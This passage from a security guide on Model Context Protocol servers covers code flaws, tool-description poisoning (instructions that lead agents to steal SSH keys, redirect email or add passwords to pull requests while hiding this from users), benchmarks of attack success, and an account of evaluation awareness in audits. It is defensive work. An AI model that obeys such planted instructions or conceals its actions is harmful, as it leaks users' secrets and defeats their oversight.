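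The case still matters for MCP because the file makes the agent rewrite its configuration, which is where Codex keeps its list of MCP servers. An attacker who can change that configuration could add a server without the developer seeing a launch command. Three months earlier, *The Kiro MCP Config Rewrite* had claimed in its subtitle that Codex's architecture made a Kiro-style attack "structurally impossible". Forever's test suggests that the claim was too confident.

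A simple precaution is to start the agent in a project folder, never in Downloads. The developer should also treat any request from the agent to edit its own settings as a request to run a new program.

### Ordinary flaws in honest servers

Even if the launch command is harmless and the server's author is honest, an attacker may still be able to exploit a mistake in the server's code. A few kinds of mistake account for most known cases. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 CVE records that a search for MCP might return and confirmed that 24 of them concerned the protocol. Most of the 24 were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Headline counts of MCP vulnerabilities may be too high, since "MCP" also stands for other things.

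**Command injection** occurs when a server inserts text from the model into a shell command and the shell runs part of that text as a separate command. *VIPER-MCP* found an example in bytebot, an agent project with 11,000 GitHub stars. One of bytebot's tools writes a file to a path supplied by the model. The code inserted that path, unchecked, into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so an attacker could use a crafted path to take over bytebot's container. The tool's description did not reveal the flaw.

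**Path traversal** lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a tool is meant to use. The server lanhu-mcp built a file path from the project ID in a web address without checking that the ID was a number, so a crafted value could point to other files on the machine.

**Missing authentication** means that a remote server accepts requests from anyone who finds its address. An attacker can then use the server's tools without exploiting any other flaw.

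Client software can have the same kinds of flaw as servers. When a remote server requires a login, it gives the client a web address to open in the browser. The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns that if the client opens the address through a shell, the shell can run commands that a malicious server has hidden in it. The mcp-remote flaw that JFrog disclosed in 2025, CVE-2025-6514, worked this way. The guidance now tells clients to reject addresses that don't begin with `http` or `https`, and never to open them through a shell.

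A more recent case is Langflow, a low-code tool for building AI agents, which can also publish its workflows as MCP tools. On 28 October 2026 IBM, its maker, disclosed four flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and required no account, according to KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026):

- CVE-2026-93680 let an attacker bypass the login. Langflow had automatic login switched on by default, and Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that a request from anyone could return a full administrator session. An earlier fix had shortened the life of the session's token but left this route open.
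- CVE-2026-110186 let an attacker run any code on the server.

A third flaw let an attacker with only a low-privilege account make Langflow's built-in assistant write and submit code containing operating system commands. The fourth exposed credentials. Only version 1.13.0 fixes all four, and IBM offers no workaround.

By Trent's description, the two critical flaws he calls an "MCP chain" are in Langflow's login and code handling, not in the protocol, so an operator who followed every MCP rule would still have been exposed.

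Attackers were already exploiting older Langflow flaws. In the last two weeks of August, CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) recorded attempts from 275 internet addresses to exploit a path traversal flaw that could expose the secret key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who has copied the key may still be able to forge logins after an upgrade, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key as well. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reported that by 1 September attackers were also using a separate flaw that let them run Python code without logging in.

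### How common are these flaws?

*VIPER-MCP* and *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined source code. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers on the public internet.

| Survey | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VIPER-MCP* | 39,884 repositories in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript | Code analysis, then attacks on the running server through an agent | 106 new flaws with working attacks; 67 have CVE numbers |
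| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with more than 100 GitHub stars | Automated code analysis | Possible weaknesses in 191 servers (86%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Connection attempts, and login tests on 119 servers | 3,233 servers (40.55%) without authentication; login flaws in all 119 |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | 34 automated test modules, then manual checks | 68 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers |

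*VIPER-MCP* found about one new flaw for every 376 repositories, while Kumar and colleagues flagged six in seven servers. Most of the gap exists because the two code surveys counted different things.

*VIPER-MCP* counted a flaw only when an agent called the right tool, the attacker's value reached a dangerous function, and the attack had a visible effect. It looked for command injection, path traversal and requests to addresses the attacker chose, and it ignored tools whose purpose is to run commands. The 106 flaws it found are therefore a minimum.

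Kumar and colleagues counted warnings from code analysis tools without testing whether an attacker could exploit them, so the 86% measures how much code deserves a closer look. Missing authorization made up 30.4% of their 15,962 findings and missing authentication another 15.3%. Neither is necessarily a fault in a local stdio server, because only the host that started it can send it requests. The researchers also had a language model draft the search rules for one of the tools and refined them until they ran without errors, but such rules can still flag safe code.

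*VIPER-MCP* also shows how much the model protects a flawed server. Agents often repaired hostile arguments before sending them, for example by escaping stray quotation marks or restoring a numeric ID. Against a server named context-sync, the attack fully worked only after eight rounds of rewording. The researchers could see how each attempt failed inside the server, which an outside attacker usually can't. So the model may stop clumsy attacks, but developers shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

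The main risk with remote servers is that strangers could reach private data. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. The company had meant the server for internal use and had forgotten to add a login.

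Zhou and colleagues tested the login process of 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to her account on another service without sharing her password. They found 325 flaws, many of which could lead to account takeover. But they could test only servers that let new client programs register themselves automatically, and 96.6% of the sample had flaws in that feature. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls. The result is worrying for servers like those tested, but it doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

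Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Padilla later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but many servers without OAuth require a fixed token or key. In the one measurement run that counted servers requiring no credentials, there were 106 out of 464, or 23%. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first contact with an authentication error, so the sample probably contained few servers with OAuth.

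The 68 reported vulnerabilities are firmer evidence, since Padilla checked each by hand. One server passed search text straight into a database query. Another had a tool that would fetch any web address, and the delay in its responses indicated that it could reach the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Padilla also found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared within three days, which suggests that many were experiments.

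Before giving a remote server any data, a developer can check whether it requires a credential. If her error-tracking server returned her company's crash reports without one, it would presumably return them to anyone else who had the address.

### What to read first in a small server

The developer can't read the code behind her error-tracking server, but she can read the diagram server's. How long that takes varies widely. Among the flawed servers that *VIPER-MCP* describes, the smallest has about 1,400 lines of code and the largest about 84,700. She could get through the first in an afternoon. For anything much longer, this order covers the most dangerous parts first:

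1. **The package as npm delivers it.** She downloads it with `npm pack` and the exact name and version, which fetches the files without installing them. The package may contain something that the repository doesn't, as the fake Oura release did. She opens it in a plain text editor, because a coding agent might obey an instruction file in the folder.
2. **The installation scripts.** In `package.json`, she looks for entries named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. These can run before the server has ever started, and `mcp-server-github` did its damage during installation. The `bin` entry in the same file shows which program npx will launch.
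3. **The startup code.** She reads that program from the top to the point where it begins waiting for requests. A diagram server should define its tools and little else. If it downloads a file, decodes a long block of text or starts an unrelated program, she stops there. MIOU's servers began their attack at this stage.
4. **Calls that reach outside the program.** She searches for functions that run commands (`exec`, `spawn` or Python's `subprocess.run`), open web addresses (`fetch`, `axios` or `requests.get`) and read files (`readFile` or `open`). Each should have an obvious purpose in a tool that draws diagrams.
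5. **The path from the model to those calls.** For each one, she traces the arguments back to see whether the model supplies them. A file path should pass a check that it stays inside one folder, and a web address should match a short list of permitted sites. Text from the model should not become part of a shell command.

Reading the server's code won't cover the packages it depends on, which may contain far more code than the server itself. If the author has published only compressed or compiled code, the person installing the server can't review it and should treat it as unread.

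Suppose she finds no sign of malice, but the tool for saving a diagram runs a drawing program through a shell command that includes a filename from the model. The author has made an honest mistake, which he can easily fix by calling the program without a shell and passing the filename as a separate argument. She reports it to him privately. She leaves the server disconnected until he publishes a corrected version, because her agent also reads crash reports, and a visitor to her web service could use one to influence the filename.

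## Reading tool descriptions for hidden instructions

While the developer waits for the corrected diagram server, she can check its tool descriptions for hidden instructions. The model reads these descriptions, so an attacker can use them to poison a tool without writing any malicious code. In her code review she looked for dangerous function calls, and the descriptions probably seemed harmless because they are only text.

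### The calculator that collected private files

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning that April, with a demonstration by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer. They built a server with a single tool, `add`, whose code returned the sum of two numbers. The tool also accepted a third argument, a piece of free text named `sidenote`, which the code never used. They connected the server to Cursor, and the attack went as follows:

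1. Cursor put the tool's definition into the model's context. After a line about adding numbers, the description contained an instruction to read Cursor's MCP settings file and an SSH key first, and to pass their contents along as the side note. It included a technical pretext and a request not to mention the files to the user.
2. The user asked for a simple sum.
3. The model opened the files, using the access that Cursor already had.
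4. It wrote a call to `add` with the two numbers in their places and the contents of the files in `sidenote`. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid part of the arguments, even in the expanded view.
5. The server received the files together with the numbers and returned the correct sum.

Invariant's published version of the description names the private SSH key, while the version in the code on Beurer-Kellner's own site names the public key, which isn't secret. Both name the settings file, where developers often keep credentials for their other servers.

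The server in this test ran on the tester's computer, so its code could have read the same files without the model's help. An attacker gains more from poisoning when the server is remote or sandboxed and can't read those files itself. Poisoning can also help a local server pass a code review, since a reviewer who searched `add` for functions that open files or web addresses would have found none.

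### Harm before the first call

In Invariant's demonstration, the user could at least have refused the call to `add`. *Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack in which the poisoned tool never has to run.

Trail of Bits wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reported on the user's workstation. In it, the company falsely claimed that the workstation's operating system needed an extra prefix before every command. The prefix was itself a command that opened the user's home folder to every other account on the machine. The applications and models that the company tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction while using other tools.

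Trail of Bits calls this line jumping because the server influences the model before the user is asked to approve anything. Approval prompts control tool calls, but a description takes effect as soon as the host adds it to the context. Refusing every call to the poisoned tool would therefore not have protected the user, who would have had to notice the strange prefix in a command from another tool. Trail of Bits doubts that many users would notice, since people often ask agents for help with things they don't know well, and some let agents run commands without approval.

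Some hosts can now hold back most tool definitions until the model searches for a suitable tool. Anthropic documents this tool search feature for Claude Code and its development kit, and GitHub documents a similar option for its Copilot command-line agent. A poisoned definition may then stay out of a session that never needs it. But once a search brings it in, it still reaches the model before any call, and an attacker could write a description that matches many searches.

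### Names, schemas and parameters

A reviewer who reads only a tool's description field can miss an attack elsewhere in the tool's definition. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that parameter descriptions reach the model just as directly and can influence it while it fills in the arguments. Their attacks also succeeded with text presented as annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour that clients should already distrust.

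Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, tested four other places in Cursor, using variations on Invariant's `add` tool:

| Where Kosman put the instruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The type of a parameter | Cursor rejected the definition as invalid |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected its call |
| An extra field that isn't part of the normal schema | The model followed the instruction |
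| The name of a parameter | The model read a private key and passed it along |

These are single demonstrations in one host, so they don't show how often each method works. Cursor's format checks stopped the two attacks that failed. Kosman notes that MCP doesn't require clients to check types so strictly, so another host might have let the first attack through.

The last test is the hardest for a reviewer to catch. The description was an ordinary line about adding numbers, and no sentence in the definition looked like an instruction. The only clue was a parameter that a calculator doesn't need.

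### How one server changes the use of another

In tool shadowing, a tool definition from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in Cursor with a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server that offered a calculator. The calculator's description contained a false technical reason for sending all email to the attacker's address. Cursor's agent did so even when the user had named another recipient. The change was visible in the log only in the arguments of the email call.

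The same thing could happen with the developer's three servers. Suppose the diagram tool's description contained a false rule that every pull request must include a copy of the database settings to keep the diagrams up to date. When the developer asks her agent to fix the checkout crash, it looks up the crash report, writes the fix and calls the code-hosting server to open a pull request. Because of the rule, it adds a settings file that contains a database password. If the repository is public, the attacker can then read the password.

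The code-hosting server worked as intended, since it received a valid request with the developer's token from the agent she had authorised. The diagram server received no call, so her log shows only calls to tools from companies she trusts. Sandboxing the diagram server wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agent carried it out with another server's credentials. She could still have caught the attack by reading the contents of the pull request before approving it.

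Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, use "tool shadowing" in a second sense, for a malicious tool whose name and description imitate those of a trusted one. A host can block exact copies of a name, as Pydantic AI, one of the products Shaikh and Montaruli tested, does. That check doesn't stop shadowing in the first sense, because the diagram tool can keep its own name and still include a rule about pull requests in its description.

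### Descriptions that advertise

Some tool developers write descriptions mainly to get the agent to choose their tool over a competitor's. *MPMA* (2025) calls this preference manipulation. In its examples, a model selects a weather tool because its description calls it the best in the world or, in a subtler version, reliable and precise.

*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two real servers, Context7 and Exa, which both look up programming documentation. Exa's description contained strong praise for its own results, along with rules that encouraged the model to use it for any task involving code. The model could then choose Exa even when the user had asked for Context7. The researchers classify this as "implicit" tool poisoning, but others use that label for attacks in which the poisoned tool never runs.

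It is useful to distinguish advertising from poisoning. A description that only promotes its own tool may cost the developer money or send the developer's questions to a company she didn't choose. A poisoned description makes the agent do something outside the tool's purpose, such as reading a key or changing a pull request. Advertising can still help an attack, because the more often the agent calls a malicious server, the more of the developer's data the server receives and the more chances it has to return hostile text.

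The boundary between a legitimate tool description and a poisoned one isn't always clear. *MCP-38* lists wording that marks a tool as preferred as one form of description poisoning. An instruction to use one tool before all others also affects the tools it displaces, so the developer has reason to object to it even if the tool's author only wanted more users.

### What the approval view leaves out

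Invariant's attacks were easier to miss because the user saw less than the model did. According to Beurer-Kellner, Cursor showed that the tool existed but not its description. These tests date from spring 2025, and Cursor may have changed its dialogs since. But Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that nothing in MCP requires the approval view to match the text that reaches the model.

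To close the gap, a host would have to:

- show the complete definition of each tool before the user approves the server, including the schema and any extra fields
- show exactly the text that it will send to the model, and flag anything in it that the screen can't display
- show every argument of a call in full before the user approves it

In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, Willison (2025) says a dialog shouldn't hide its scrollbars, because users may then miss part of a tool call's argument. He also wants hosts to alert users when a tool's description changes.

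Such a display would help only people who read it, and a developer with several large servers may face dozens of definitions. It would be better if the software also checked them. Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks for building agents and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model without validation. They filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all. Their audit didn't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, so it doesn't show what those hosts check.

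Many models now resist this kind of attack. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the attack success rate ranged from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Reading a small server's tool definitions is still worthwhile with one of the more resistant models, because it takes little time compared with replacing stolen credentials.

### A review of the diagram server's definitions

The developer can review the definitions without involving her agent:

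1. She gets the definitions from the running server. The source code isn't enough, because a server can assemble its descriptions when it starts. GitHub's server, for example, lets whoever runs it replace any description through a setting, according to the newsletter Next Gen Operator. She starts the diagram server in a sandbox, since launching it runs its code, and uses a small test client to send `tools/list` and save the complete reply. With no model connected, nothing can act on the text.
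2. Before she reads the reply, she writes down what each tool is for and what information it needs. A persuasive description can make an odd requirement seem reasonable, so it helps to decide first.
3. She opens the reply in an editor that reveals unusual characters, and compares every field with her note. If a passage is in a language she can't read, she has it translated before she decides.
4. She rejects the server if a definition refers to another server's tools, asks for secrecy, or mentions files and credentials that the tool doesn't need. An urgent warning or an appeal to legal compliance doesn't excuse any of these.
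5. She keeps the saved reply, so that she can compare later versions with it.

For the diagram tool, her comparison might look like this:

| Part of the definition | What she would expect | What she would question |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `draw_schema` | The name of a tool on another server |
| Description | What the tool draws and in which formats | Rules for other tasks |
| Parameters | Table names, image format, filename | Free text with no stated use, or a name that refers to keys or passwords |
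| Defaults and permitted values | `svg` or `png` | A path outside the project |
| Annotations and extra fields | A short hint, such as "read-only" | Sentences that give the model orders |

A tool definition may reasonably mention another tool on the same server. A database diagram server, for example, might have one tool that lists the tables and another that draws them, and the agent needs to know which to call first. A reviewer should be much more suspicious if the definition mentions pull requests, which have nothing to do with drawing diagrams.

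Anthropic uses similar criteria to review servers for Claude's directory. It rejects descriptions that interfere with Claude's use of other tools, make Claude fetch behavioural instructions from outside sources, contain hidden or encoded instructions, or promote products and services. A developer can apply the same rules to a server that Anthropic has never reviewed.

A reviewer shouldn't reject a server merely because its descriptions are poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions often misstate or leave out important behaviour. Of the 52 tools that Ye, Zhang and colleagues examined, 19 had only minimal descriptions with little guidance on use, and seven didn't describe their arguments. A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence of malice, but it may still be a reason to question the server's developer, since the model can misuse a poorly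 described tool.

If she asked her everyday coding agent to do the review, a model that can already read her files and use her other servers would be reading the suspect text. An automated scanner without that access avoids this problem, but it can miss attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a simple pattern-matching scanner, which caught 20 of their 45 attacks.

Suppose the diagram server passes on every point except that its description includes an instruction to use the tool first for any question about the database. This is advertising, and the author may have added it because agents kept overlooking his tool. She asks him to remove it in the same release that fixes the filename flaw, because it might lead her agent to call the diagram tool for questions that have nothing to do with diagrams.

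### Descriptions generated from the code

The developer could also delete the sentence from her own copy of the server. Some researchers go further and propose that the host ignore the author's descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) takes the more moderate position that clients should check that a description matches the code before they expose the tool to a model, and that registries should require a match before publication.

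TRUSTDESC, the system that Ye, Zhang and colleagues built, writes new descriptions from the source code in three stages:

1. It finds the function that runs when the agent calls the tool, follows the calls that function makes, and removes code that the tool can never reach.
2. It deletes all comments, shortens long names and filters out promotional words. A language model then describes what the remaining code does.
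3. It turns the description's claims into small tasks and has an agent carry them out with the tool. It drops claims that fail and claims that it can't test in this way.

The third stage matters because the language model makes mistakes of its own. It wrote that one spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test showed that the tool rejected such formulas, and the system corrected the description.

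Invariant's calculator shows why this approach can work. Its code never opened a file, so a description based on the code should not mention one. The researchers tried TRUSTDESC on seven publicly available poisoned or promotional descriptions, including versions of the calculator, and none of the harmful or promotional wording appeared in the new descriptions. This small test covered only the wording, and the researchers did not attack an agent that used the new descriptions.

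An agent also completed more of the 208 tasks with the full generated descriptions, 87.7% on average compared with 84.1% with the originals. The gain is small, but it suggests that a host could replace descriptions without making tools harder to use. With the cheapest commercial model in the test, a description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to produce.

The approach loses some information, however. A comment may explain why a tool exists, when to avoid it or which unit a number is in, which may not be clear from the code alone. The generated descriptions also conveyed security checks only weakly. When the researchers offered an agent a choice between an original tool and a copy with the security checks removed, both with generated descriptions, it still chose the less secure copy 41.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

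An attacker can also try to influence the new description through the names of functions and variables. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rename these to make a tool more attractive. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. The researchers take this as a sign of resilience, but an attacker could keep the names from the best round, so the highest rate matters more than the trend. Parameter names pose a further problem because the server expects arguments under the names it defined. Unless the host translates them, a name like the one in Kosman's test could still reach the model.

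TRUSTDESC also assumes that the code isn't openly malicious, so it can't replace the checks on a server's source and code. It needs the source code, and the prototype handles only Python and TypeScript. That may be enough for the diagram server, but the error-tracking server's code stays on the tracking company's machines. The developer can save and read that server's definitions, but neither she nor her host can compare them with what the server does.

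## Measuring how often agents follow poisoned descriptions

The developer found no poisoning in the diagram server's definitions, but she could have missed something, and the next server she considers may have sixty tools to check. If she misses a poisoned description, the outcome depends largely on whether the model follows it. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For poisoned descriptions, published rates range from less than 1% to nearly 100%. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from how researchers test them.

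### What counts as a success

Suppose a poisoned description contains an instruction to send a password file to an attacker. A tester could count the attack as successful when the model writes the tool call, when the host executes it, when the attacker's machine receives a request, or only when the file arrives. Counting success at a later stage gives a lower rate.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models and recorded how far each attack got. They planted a file with a unique marker in the agent's workspace and ran a canary server, which only logs whatever reaches it. They counted 2,113 successes in 9,215 valid tests, or 22.9%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.4% to 49.7%. In 1,371 of the successes, the evidence was a tool call the agent had sent. In another 487, the canary server received a request without the secret, and in the remaining 255 it received the secret. If only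 those 255 counted, the overall rate would be 2.8%.

The lower figure understates how vulnerable the agents were, though. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. The tool only returned a dummy reply in this test, but a real attacker could have used whatever the call contained.

Researchers also have to decide which tests to include. Shaikh and Montaruli left out those that ended in an error. For Claude Fable 5, these errors occurred when the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model answered. Counting them as successful attacks would raise Fable 5's attack success rate from 0.4% to 13.5%, even though the blocked requests didn't help the attacker.

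### MCPTox and the models of 2025

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the first large benchmark for tool poisoning, appeared in August 2025 and used 353 genuine tools from 45 real servers. For each test, the researchers put one server's tool definitions into the model's context, added a poisoned tool, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it wrote. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the poisoned description's instructions using a genuine tool, for example by reading a private key before creating a file. The researchers judged only the written call, so they didn't establish that any harm would have followed.

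The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. The most effective type of attack changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. It succeeded in 46.7% of attempts.

A failed attack did not necessarily mean that the model had resisted it. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, explicitly did so in less than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of all failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted this as a failure because it was less stealthy, but a developer would still have reason to worry.

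More capable models were often more susceptible. o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the average rate from about 15% to about 45% in the four Qwen3 models that could run with or without it. Wang and colleagues think more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. The evidence that larger models are more susceptible is weaker. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was less susceptible than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less susceptible than the 32-billion one.

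The other models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and members of the Llama 3.1, Phi, Gemma and Mistral families. Newer models have since superseded them, and ability no longer predicts susceptibility in a simple way. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests from July 2026, Anthropic's three newest models had rates below 2%, while its older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 reached 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that a company's work on alignment matters more than a model's size or age. This is plausible, but they didn't examine how the companies trained their models.

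### Thirty-two poisoned tools in containers

In the May 2026 benchmark *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues gave eight models 32 poisoned tools and let the attacks run inside Docker containers, which they reset before each test. All the models used the same host, Cline. After each run, scripts collected file changes and logs, and a person checked them for the harm the attacker had intended.

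Average attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 89.7% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 98.0%. The models also completed the user's own task in 92% or more of cases on average, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. These models are now out of date.

Four of the models also appear in MCPTox, and attacks succeeded more often against all four here. The success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was 34.3% in MCPTox and 89.3% here. The test of success was stricter here, which should have lowered the rates, so the difference probably lies in the attacks or the host. Some of the attacks also made smaller requests. In one example, a weather tool requested a list of the files on the user's desktop, which a model may not recognise as harmful.

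The exact percentages may be unreliable because they don't seem to fit the reported number of runs. Each model had 160 runs across six risk categories. In five of those categories, at least one model has a rate of 98%, which would take at least 40 runs per category, or 200 in all. The broad result, that these models followed most of the poisoned descriptions, doesn't depend on a few percentage points.

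Liu and colleagues also saw some DeepSeek and Claude models detect the damage afterwards and try to undo it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. Such repairs can help with a file, but an agent can't take back a key it has already sent.

### Does the host matter more than the model?

Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven hosts in November 2025 and published the comparison in March 2026 in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. They tried four attacks on each host, using poisoned descriptions to try to make the agent read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, or download and run a script.

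| Host | Model | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Several, on default settings | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 3 |

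Huang and colleagues summarise this as a range from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. But Claude Desktop's 0% excludes a partial success, and by the same rule four other hosts also score 0%, including Langflow, which had three partial successes. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a terminal, where the researchers say the agent can't create such a link. This protects the user, but it means the test can't show whether the model would have followed the poisoned description.

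Four attacks are also too few to estimate a rate. If each attack independently had a 50% chance of success, a host would still stop all four about once in 16 tries. For a host that stopped all four, the true attack success rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The table is better evidence of specific weaknesses. The Cursor version the researchers tested let an agent read private files and pass them on without a warning, which was worth fixing whatever the overall rate.

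The results don't establish the researchers' argument that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, because Cursor ran a different mix of models from the other hosts. The three hosts that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same score, though each partly failed a different attack.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models in 11 agent frameworks and through OpenAI's plain API. Nine of these 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, a far narrower range than between models. But for a single model, the rate typically varied by about 10 percentage points across the nine set-ups, and for Llama 4 Maverick it varied by 36.5 points. So the model seems to matter most, but a model's score in one host may not hold in another. Frameworks also lack some protections that a finished host can add, such as a clear approval prompt.

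### The attacker's effort

Most benchmarks use fixed attacks, while a real attacker can keep rewording a description. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches, counting an attack as successful when the agent called the targeted tool with a value the attacker had chosen. On MCPTox tasks, with Qwen3.8-27B and no defences, fixed wording succeeded in 73% to 77% of attempts. The researchers' method, which revises the wording after each failure, reached 88%.

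Some other automated methods did worse than the fixed wording despite the extra effort, and one that succeeded in 82% to 100% of its practice requests succeeded much less often on requests it hadn't seen. Attackers face the same problem because they don't know what the developer will ask.

Developers may gain a little protection by making specific requests. Dai and colleagues found that attacks were less successful on MCPTox than on two other benchmarks, and they attribute this to MCPTox's requests, which name exact values such as a file path. A poisoned description has to override what the user wrote. Invariant Labs' email attack did this, so a precise request does not guarantee protection.

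### What the system cards measure

Companies usually release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Recent cards include results for prompt injection, but these may not apply to poisoned definitions.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 concern hostile content that an agent meets while it works, which can arrive through emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories or tool responses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, as of August 2026. By this description, the tests cover what tools return but not how servers define them. The security company NeuralTrust points to a weaker result in the same system card. Sol resisted known attacks through connectors almost perfectly, but scored only 0.910 out of 1 on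 a harder test that involved search and function calls.

Anthropic's published attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reported that in June, the success rate of adaptive attacks in coding was 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its higher rate may reflect a harder test.

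Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for those models again has a section on prompt injection in agents. Developers can't tell from rates for a whole setting, such as coding, how the model treats a poisoned definition.

The poisoning results above for Gemini cover only the 2.5 generation, which Google has since replaced, so they don't show how well its current models resist poisoned descriptions.

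An agent that resists hostile tool outputs may still follow poisoned tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues moved attacks written for tool outputs into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. GPT-5.6 Luna shows a similar gap. OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded against it 2.94% of the time, while Dai and colleagues' poisoned descriptions succeeded 62.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The tests also differ in that Dai and colleagues tuned their descriptions and counted a wrong argument as a successful attack. Even so, the 2.94% figure isn't a sound estimate of how often poisoned descriptions succeed.

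Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. Those audits weren't prompt-injection tests, and the model's card gives little information on whether the awareness made it behave better or worse. If it made the model more careful, attack success rates measured in tests would be too low.

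### From one session to 200

A low rate of following poisoned descriptions offers less protection if the agent meets the same attack many times. Once a developer has connected a poisoned server, every session that loads its definitions exposes the agent to the attack. A developer who starts four such sessions each working day will reach 200 in ten weeks.

Suppose that each exposed session independently has a 1% chance of a successful attack. The chance that a session passes safely is 0.99, and the chance that all 200 do is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

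1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%

The chance passes 50% after 69 sessions. With a rate of 0.4% per session, it would be about 55% after 200.

This calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, but they often aren't, because the same model tends to react the same way to the same description and a similar request. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice, 93.5% of the individual tests gave the same verdict both times. If each verdict had been drawn independently with a 22.9% chance, only about 65% would have matched.

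In the extreme case, the attack always succeeds against one in every 100 combinations of model, host and task, and never against the other 99. The average success rate is still 1%, but a developer who uses one combination for all 200 sessions has only a 1% chance of ever being a victim. Real cases lie between this extreme and an independent 1% risk in each session, so her risk over 200 similar sessions is between 1% and 87%.

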